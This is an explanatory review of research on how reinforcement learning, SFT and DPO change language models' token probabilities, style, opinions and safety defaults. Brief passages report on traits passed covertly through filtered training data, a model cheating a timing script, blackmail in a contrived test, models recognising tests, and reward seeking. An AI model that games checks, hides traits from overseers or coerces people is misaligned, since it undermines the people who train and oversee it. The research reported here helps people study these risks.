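Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation that doesn't need a KL penalty. They argue that when many policies solve a task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the starting model, because it trains on the model's own responses. SFT can end at a policy much further from the starting model.

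Researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some by GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by SFT on the same prompts. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as common sense, factual knowledge and coding. The RL models learned the new task and kept nearly all their earlier scores, while the SFT models reached similar accuracy only by losing some of their old abilities.

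To find out what determined the loss, the researchers built a much smaller test in which a network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct, so the task has many perfect solutions. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in this loss, whichever training method they used. In the language models the figure was 71%. Changes in the weights or activations were much worse predictors.

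Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and makes the wrong ones less likely. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. A method that rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored its wrong ones behaved like GRPO. Another used wrong answers but behaved like SFT, because all its examples came from elsewhere. So the important difference was that reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses.

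In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT therefore doesn't necessarily change a model broadly, and part of the dense shift that Meng and colleagues measured after SFT probably came from using another model's text as training data.

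Keeping only the correct answers preserves the ratio between equally rewarded styles, as does maximizing reward under a KL penalty. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in prose 30% of the time, a correct answer as a list 20% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale the rest, we get 60% prose and 40% lists. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, the lowest of any policy that is always correct. A policy that always gives a correct answer as a list is just as accurate, but its divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. SFT on examples that all use lists would pull the model towards that policy.

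Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect policy, but the proof assumes that every round fits the rescaled distribution almost exactly and that the family of policies has a simpler geometry than a neural network has. Ordinary training takes small steps, which can favour the more common of two equally good options because training samples it more often. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable score for each of its three options, and we raise the expected reward by small gradient steps with no penalty. By the time 90% of its answers are correct, prose has risen from 60% of the correct ones to about 69%. The general tendency to stay close is well supported, but it doesn't guarantee that a neutral feature keeps its exact frequency.

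*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the smaller losses to training on the model's own responses, not to the KL penalty or the way GRPO calculates advantages. SFT on responses from the starting model didn't match reinforcement learning, but SFT on responses the current model generated anew for each epoch greatly reduced forgetting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but the amount wasn't negligible. Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after SFT. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty measures how far the model has moved on the current task, while forgetting depends on how far it has moved on earlier ones. A small change on the current task's prompts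 implies a small change on the earlier tasks' prompts only if the prompts are similar.

Sparse changes in probabilities are also different from sparse changes in weights. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this sparsity in their own models came from bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. When they trained with a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

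### What a sparse shift can hide

The 83% figure counts every position equally, including those where the model had almost no choice. Once a model has written the first half of the name "Siegel", the second half is close to certain, and so is the next digit when it copies a number. Training could transform a model's style without affecting such positions, so to judge whether style persists, we would want the share that shifted among positions where the model had a real choice. Suppose that 80% of positions in a text are forced and that the 17% that shift all fall among the rest. Then 85% of the positions with a real choice have changed. The true figure for DAPO must be lower, because Meng and colleagues found that some uncertain positions did not shift and some confident ones did.

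The divergence measurements can also miss changes in less probable tokens. For the main results, the researchers kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, as they did when generating the text. If the leading token has a probability of 80% in both models, it is the only one kept, and the measured divergence is zero however much the probabilities of the other tokens change. The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions barely moved. Truncation therefore doesn't explain the finding, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself gives little weight to rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and the other tokens keep their proportions, the divergence is only about 0.0007.

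The prompts are a further limit. Meng and colleagues used competition mathematics, science questions and the models' own training problems, none of which gives much opportunity to be warm, blunt or evasive. Huan and colleagues tried something closer to conversation by asking their models to write a resignation email. They found 14 tokens in the RL model's email that the base model would have ranked differently, and 158 in the SFT model's. The SFT model's shifted tokens included many repetitions of "Wait", a habit from its mathematical reasoning. The RL model's included "formally", "much" and "grown". The researchers describe the RL model's shifts as relevant to the task, but its training did not reward word choice in resignation letters, and 14 such shifts could alter the tone of a short email.

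Finally, shifts that are tiny at each position can add up over a response. Suppose a reply has 500 positions at which a certain stock phrase could begin, and training raises its probability at each of them from 0.1% to 0.2%, whatever came before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position is about 0.00009, a thousand times below the threshold of 0.1, so the analysis would count none of the 500 as shifted. But the chance that the phrase appears at least once goes from

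1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39% to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ = 63%.

A regular user would probably notice that.

The KL divergence for a whole response is likewise the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over responses from the first of the two models. In this example it is about 0.0004 per position and 0.19 for the reply, roughly half the divergence produced by the change from 50% to 90% in the earlier "Yes" and "Sure" example. Huan and colleagues' figure of 0.019 for everyday instructions also looks less negligible when summed over a reply. If it is the average per token over the RL model's own replies, a 400-token reply has a total divergence of 7.6. A typical reply of that length would then be about 2,000 times as probable under the RL model as under the base model, even though the two models' predictions are very similar at almost every position.

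## How can training on one response change the probability of another?

A training update also affects tokens it doesn't target. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so lowering one raises others. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change its predictions for others. When one model learns from another's outputs, it can pick up traits that don't appear in the text.

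### Pushing one token down

A network gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and an update lowers the log-probability of the third. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to the three logits is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). A step of size 1 in the opposite direction therefore adds 0.7 to the first logit, adds 0.2 to the second and subtracts 0.9 from the third. The new probabilities are

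0.70 × e^0.7 / 1.695 = 0.83

0.20 × e^0.2 / 1.695 = 0.14

0.10 × e^−0.9 / 1.695 = 0.02

where 1.695 is the sum of the three numerators. The second token has lost more than a quarter of its probability, although the update didn't penalise it. Its logit rose, but the first token's rose much more. The first token was 3.5 times as likely as the second before the step and is 5.8 times as likely afterwards. At the optimum under a KL penalty, two tokens with the same reward keep their ratio, but a single gradient step doesn't preserve it.

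The side effect is worst when the penalised token is already unlikely. For a small step, another token gains probability only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the penalised token's probability. Here that threshold is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44, and only the first token exceeds it. If the update penalises the first token instead, the threshold is negative, so both other tokens gain probability.

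This gives reinforcement learning an advantage over training on fixed pairs. A model that samples its own responses draws the third token 10% of the time. If that token's reward is 1 lower than the others', the average update has the same direction as the step above but a tenth of its size (or a third, if the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in GRPO). DPO can use rejected responses from a fixed dataset, so it may repeatedly penalise a response the model would almost never write.

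### How an update reaches other prompts

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one gradient step into three factors. If a model takes a step of size η on a training example u, its log-probabilities on another example o change by approximately

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example. For SFT, it equals the model's predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability, so it shrinks as the model learns the example.

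The empirical neural tangent kernel, K(o, u), measures how much the weight changes that move the logits on u also move those on o. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one for a logit on o and one for a logit on u.

A(o) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. In the three-token example, the second logit rises by 0.2 and the average rise is 0.44, so by the formula the second token's log-probability falls by 0.24. It actually falls by 0.33. The two values differ because the formula is accurate only for small steps.

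Ren and Sutherland illustrated the formula with handwritten digits. Training a network on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for pictures of a 9, because the digits look alike. They then fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of other possible answers to 500 of the prompts.

During SFT, rephrasings of the example answer at first became more likely along with it. As the model learned the example, G shrank, and the rephrasings lost probability to the exact wording. Scrambled versions of the answer lost probability from the start. Answers to other questions in the training set kept gaining probability, even when the researchers paired them with the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the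 answer to another.

Ren and Sutherland found that training on one answer written by ChatGPT also raised the probability of others, however much they differed in meaning. They suspect this happens because the answers share ChatGPT's preferred idioms or phrases. If so, fine-tuning on another model's answers about chemistry could also change how a model writes about gardening.

The formula describes a single step. To apply it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. They checked this in their experiments, but it may not hold in a much longer run.

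### The squeezing effect in DPO

When Ren and Sutherland trained the same models with DPO, the rejected answers became less likely, as intended. But the preferred answers eventually became less likely too, as did rephrasings of both. They therefore looked at the most likely token at each position. Over eight epochs, the average total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-probability of the preferred answers had risen during SFT.

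Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Penalising a response that is already unlikely moves probability from almost every alternative to the most likely one, as in the three-token example. They prove that this happens in logistic regression, and the DPO experiments fit the same pattern, although interactions between tokens make the effect more complicated in a language model.

Penalizing rejected responses can change features unrelated to the reward, which is a problem for the prediction that those features stay as they were. Suppose a model's most likely opening is "Great question", and no response in the training pairs uses it. The penalties can still make that opening more common, because it was already likely and not because the reward favors it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same effect may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

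Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are less unlikely when DPO starts to penalize them. ChatGPT, as the judge, preferred this model's answers to those of an ordinary SFT model in 47% of comparisons before DPO and in 69% after both models had four epochs of DPO.

### When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and this ratio can rise while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024).

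In experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" after a round of SFT, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

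Training on one response can change the probability of another because a model computes every token's logit from the same hidden state. The last layer holds a vector for each token, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the current hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose developers prefer "No" to "Never", and the vectors have only two coordinates, one for agreement and one for everyday use, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), whose inner product is 2 with "Yes", 0 with "No" and −2 with "Never". The push therefore raises the logit of "Yes" but not of "No", because "Never" is the more negative of the two answers and subtracting it leaves a direction towards agreement. This example ignores the changes that training also makes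 to the vectors themselves.

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training on those prompts favoured one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

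The researchers could predict which pairs caused the damage. For each answer in a pair, they summed the model's hidden states across the answer. They then took the inner product of the two sums and subtracted the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. The higher this score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, whereas counting differences in wording did not predict the fall. After the scores were adjusted for answer length, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores increased refusals instead of reducing them. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning, where DPO has worked well. Even there, a shift from one good answer to another could change the tone or wording.

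The problem also occurs when the training responses are sampled from the model itself. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied one GRPO update for each mathematics question, measured the change in the probability of the correct answers, and reset the model. Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Penalizing a wrong answer also penalizes the steps it shares with correct ones.

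Removing the penalties made the correct answers' log-probabilities rise much more, but average test performance fell by 1.3%, so the penalties are useful overall despite their side effects. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools and finds that low-probability wrong answers have an outsized influence, as the three-token example suggests.

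In GRPO, the advantages in a group of answers add up to zero, so the direct updates to wording that all the answers share cancel out if every token counts equally. For example, if every answer opens with "Okay, let's see", the probability of that opening can change only through updates to other tokens.

### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger side effect, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. They also found the effect when the training data was code or chain-of-thought reasoning instead of numbers.

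Their theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in the teacher's direction. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, which produces the love of owls. The difference also changes the teacher's outputs on number prompts, by approximately JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is

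η · ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So unless Δ has no effect on the number outputs, the student moves partly in the direction that made the teacher love owls. As *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows, a small enough step of this kind also brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

The theorem gives the direction of the movement but not its size, and other parts of the update could strengthen or weaken the preference. The theorem also implies that a model has nothing to learn from a teacher identical to itself, since Δ is then zero. That may be one reason training on a model's own responses tends to change it less.

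The argument requires shared initial weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers gives it a similar shift. Adding the student's shift to the original model reproduced much of the preference without fine-tuning, and removing that shift from the student eliminated over half of the effect. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the trait doesn't transfer between them.

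But newer experiments show that it sometimes does. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. They varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data in Pythia-160M, a small base model. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much its probability of doing so exceeded its matched control's.

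| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights make transfer much stronger in these models, but they aren't necessary, since transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. Tang and colleagues caution that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at modelling language.

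Some of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Replacing the teacher's sequences with random draws that matched the frequencies of its first numbers still produced 40–92% of the original transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in instruction-tuned models, so the way transfer happens seems to vary from model to model.

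Developers often distil by training a student to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled text. When Tang and colleagues did this on text written by the student, preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Filtering the text for animals didn't prevent this, because the teacher's probabilities still contained information about animal words. When the student matched probabilities for only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but there was almost none from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. A developer who distils several specialist models into one could pass on habits that no one would find by reading the training text.

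### Traces in the activations

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's activations on ordinary text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as teaching false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of random web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

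When the researchers translated the averages into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. For example, "Culinary" was among the tokens for a model trained on false baking facts. The researchers also added the differences back into the fine-tuned models at greater strength. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences then mentioned "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

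GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had this information and up to five prompts to test on them. It did so for 39% when it had 50 prompts but no information about activations.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on web text improved in two of them, so the trace had been affecting next-token probabilities on unrelated text. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much internally that the web-text test was inconclusive.

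If a constant theme causes the traces, more varied data should weaken them. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. One web sample for every ten examples made the traces much weaker. With two web samples for every example, adding back the differences had almost no effect on what the models wrote about. But the models sometimes learned the intended facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

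The method detected few or no traces of ordinary, broad chat training. This suggests that such training adds little or no constant bias, but the averages could miss changes that differ between contexts. For example, a chat model might become warmer on personal questions and terser on technical ones without a consistent shift at the start of random web pages.

### What happens on ordinary prompts

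Very small updates can have measurable effects on unrelated prompts. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on real conversations. They gave each model the one-letter prompt "x" and compared the log-probabilities of the first output token with those of the original model. They detected a change after a single ordinary fine-tuning step on one conversation. They designed the test to distinguish changes from numerical noise, so it can detect even a tiny shift, but it doesn't show how much other prompts are affected.

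In *ReMiT*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the size of such shifts. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on text that neither had written, taken from the high-quality data used late in pretraining. Most tokens had similar probabilities under both models, but the gaps were larger at words such as "Therefore" and "So". However, much of the text involved reasoning, and training the base model on this kind of data closed a good part of the gap before any reinforcement learning.

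The near-zero divergences in *Sparse but Critical* also come from mathematics and science problems. No published study appears to have measured how much production-scale training changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens on ordinary prompts. Such a study would need checkpoints from before and after each training stage, a fixed set of everyday conversations, and a comparison that includes unlikely tokens as well as the most likely ones.

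## At which stage are tone, phrasing and other defaults set?

SFT sets many of a released model's defaults, and later training often leaves them close to where SFT put them. The evidence for this is fairly good for opinions and safety behaviour, because researchers have compared checkpoints from before and after individual stages. It is weaker for tone and phrasing, because most studies of style compare a base model with a finished chat model and can't separate the effects of the stages in between. Preference training can also change a default a lot if the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones in that respect.

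### Style in base models and finished models

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured how often 13 models used 24 features of style, including semicolons, numbered lists and the phrase "delve into". Each model wrote 1,000 responses to a set of 15 essay prompts, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. Mahapatra divided each feature's frequency in a model's responses by its frequency in a large sample of human-written text, so a ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do.

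For four base models, Mahapatra also tested a version that the developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions (an "instruct" version). The table shows the average ratio across features and how many features differed from the human rate by more than 10%.

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruct | Features off the human rate, base | Features off the human rate, instruct | p-value for the change in ratio |
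|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 18 | 22 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 20 | 22 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 20 | 22 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 17 | 18 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra's data don't support the conclusions that RLHF doesn't make models' style diverge further from human writing and that fine-tuning is not the source of the "AI voice". Mahapatra draws both conclusions from the fact that none of the differences was statistically significant.

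The comparison doesn't isolate RLHF, because each pair compares a base model with the finished one, with no stage in between. Mahapatra notes that the two Llama instruct models had RLHF as well as instruction tuning, and treats this as separating the two effects. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a forecasting study that relies on a similar contrast, acknowledges that this contrast bundles RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimisation, and that Meta doesn't release the intermediate checkpoints. Comparing the Llama pairs with the other two doesn't separate the effects either, since those come from different developers with different data. The Mistral pair also compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model.

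A p-value above 0.25 is also poor evidence that nothing changed. It means only that differences this large would appear fairly often by chance if fine-tuning had no effect. For the OLMo pair, the p-value was 0.26 even though the average ratio rose almost thirteenfold, to 104.6. Most of that rise came from Markdown headers, which the instruct model used at 2,097 times the human rate and which contributed about 87 of the 104.6.

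A standard t-test can hardly ever detect a change of this kind. If training changes one of 24 features by an amount M and leaves the other 23 alone, the average change is M/24 and its standard error is also M/24. The t-statistic is therefore 1 and the p-value about 0.33, however large M is. The counts of features in the table suggest the opposite of Mahapatra's conclusion, since all four instruct models differed from the human rate on more features than their base models did. With only four pairs, though, even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.125 on a sign test.

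The ratios also depend heavily on which human text is used as the baseline. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a corpus called Dolma and the others with the Pile, in which Markdown headers are about 800 times as common. The OLMo instruct model wrote roughly one header per 1,100 tokens, which is 2,097 times the human rate in Dolma but would be 2.6 times the rate in the Pile.

Both corpora contain many kinds of documents, while the prompts asked only for essays. Mahapatra argues that this "context shift" causes much of the divergence, because chat models are mostly asked for formal, explanatory prose. That is plausible, and it means the ratios reflect differences in the kind of text being written as well as changes in wording. Human essays on the same 15 topics would have been a better baseline.

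One result suggests that fine-tuning isn't always responsible for chatbot-like phrases. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B overused "delve into" more than any other model tested, at 178 times the human rate. However, recent base models may have learned such phrases from chatbots, since their pretraining data can include text that other language models wrote. For that reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a cleaner example of a base model.

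Developers can also push the same habit in opposite directions. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words. Markdown features fell from 28 in the base model's essays to 5 in the instruct model's, and em dashes fell from four to none. One of OpenAI's models, by contrast, used 14 em dashes per 1,000 words. Four em dashes is a small sample, and if both Llama versions used them equally often, all four would still appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. The paper attributes the changes to RLHF, but this comparison also covers all of fine-tuning.

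### What a model inherits from its SFT data

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a response. After training on 10,000 responses from each model, it was right for 97.1% of responses it hadn't seen, compared with 20% for guessing. Given only the first token of a response, it was right about 50% of the time.

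The classifier relied on more than wording. Its accuracy was still 91.4% when the team retrained it on paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini, and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Accuracy fell to 58.1% only when the team reduced each response to a one-paragraph summary. Paraphrases and translations keep a response's points and level of detail, so the models must differ in these as well. Removing a model's characteristic phrases would leave these other defaults in place.

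Four base models were also recognisable, with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for their instruct versions. When the team blanked out the words and kept only formatting such as headers, lists and bold type, the gap was much larger, with accuracy of 38.5% for the base models and 77.7% for the instruct models. Guessing would give 25%. Fine-tuning probably adds much of the distinctive formatting, although the prompts also differed, since the base models continued web text and the instruct models answered conversational requests.

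To find out how much style comes from SFT data, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama's instruct model and another on answers from Gemma's, and the classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the classifier's accuracy depended more on differences in the SFT data than on differences between the base models.

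This is good evidence that SFT is enough to set a model's style. But these experiments included no preference training after SFT, so they don't show whether such training would have changed that style.

### Opinions before and after preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through both stages, but they tracked opinions rather than style. They used 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across 11 topics. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. They defined drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints, and drift time as the fraction of training that passes before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest level.

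The team began with SFT on four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a position on immigration, but the models learned one from the answers, as we would expect from a loss that applies to every token of the example.

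Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training to the SFT models: DPO; SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model; and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They describe the drift on ordinary preference data as minimal or absent, which slightly understates it. On abortion, immigration and climate change, the three topics for which they print figures, the probability of a neutral answer fell with every algorithm, by between 0.05 and 0.24. The average fall was 0.13, about a third of the rise that SFT on WildChat caused on immigration. SimPO also raised support on climate change by 0.27. Preference training left the opinions that SFT had taught mostly in place, but made them less neutral.

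### The gap between preferred and rejected responses

Preference training depends on differences within pairs, whereas SFT depends on how common something is in the examples. Suppose 70% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in a dataset are neutral on political questions. If the pairing is random, only the preferred response is neutral in 21% of pairs, and only the rejected one is neutral in another 21%, so their effects on neutrality roughly cancel. SFT on the preferred responses alone would still pull the model towards 70% neutrality, wherever it started.

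If 80% of the preferred responses and 60% of the rejected ones are neutral instead, the overall share is still 70%, but 32% of pairs favour neutrality and only 12% count against it. Preference training would therefore tend to make the model more neutral. In the selection equation, neutrality now has a positive selective advantage, which it lacked in the first dataset.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in common preference datasets take similar positions and often differ only in style or tone. This explains why preference training changed opinions so little. But the result shouldn't be extended to style, because preference training will change style when the pairs differ in style.

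To test whether a larger gap would move opinions, the team had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained Llama-3-3B to prefer the supporting answers and, in separate runs, the opposing ones. When trained toward support, DPO raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, more than SFT had changed any of the stances reported above. SimPO raised it by 0.15. When trained toward opposition, DPO moved the model only partway, and opposition didn't become its dominant stance. The SFT model had rarely opposed immigration, so the outcome still depended on the model's stance after SFT.

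PPO barely changed the model's support in either case (by 0.00 and −0.02). Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its KL penalty, and the model did drift more when they reduced the penalty. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had raised support on immigration by 0.11 with ordinary preference data. What the reward model learned from each dataset may also have mattered. So a clear contrast in the data can produce a large change, but it doesn't always.

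### Gemini and Olmo 3

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports a comparison at much larger scale. Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data alone, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

In some tests, the model faced a dilemma in which one option was misaligned, and an automated rater judged its choice and whether it appeared to recognise the test. Others measured how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding environment, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and a rater checked whether it cheated the timing script. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They found the two versions "remarkably similar"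 across the tests, although they had expected later training to matter more.

This is strong evidence about Gemini because the researchers used a production model and measured the level of each behaviour directly, but they warn against applying it to other model families. Readers of the post raised some reasonable objections. One suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result is little evidence of what stronger training could do. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pretraining, since the comparison has no untuned model. A third asked what counts as SFT, since developers can use SFT to copy the behaviour of a model given a carefully written system prompt.

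The source of the SFT examples also complicates the result. A follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examines three odd traits of the SFT-only Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. It traces the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model behind the SFT data. It also reports that filtering the data often fails to remove such traits. If the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, a habit that appears to come from the student's SFT may have begun in that earlier training.

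Outside researchers can't repeat the Gemini experiment, but they can do something similar with Olmo 3, because its developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints saved after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. According to Ai2, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire changed individual components of the pipeline and compared the results with the official checkpoints.

DPO had a clearer effect in Olmo 3 than the later stages had in Gemini. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741, which fits the idea that the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses determines which values change.

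Smaller studies of the same models give mixed results. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* compares all four checkpoints and concludes that fine-tuning alters how faithfully the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, though the author presents this as a proof of concept. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tests whether a model tends to favour whatever its grader rewards over the intended task. Apollo Research and OpenAI, which developed the test, had reported an effect of RLVR, but vigji did not find it in Olmo 3. Together, these comparisons show that SFT isn't the decisive stage for every behaviour or every model.

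### A bias that survived each method

Some defaults are set before any fine-tuning. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied covert bias about speakers of African American English. They put tweets in that dialect into prompts such as "He says '…'. He is" and recorded the probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to words such as "brilliant", then did the same with Standard American English versions of the tweets. The association score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over tweets and prompts. A score of 0.175 means the word is typically about 19% more likely after African American English.

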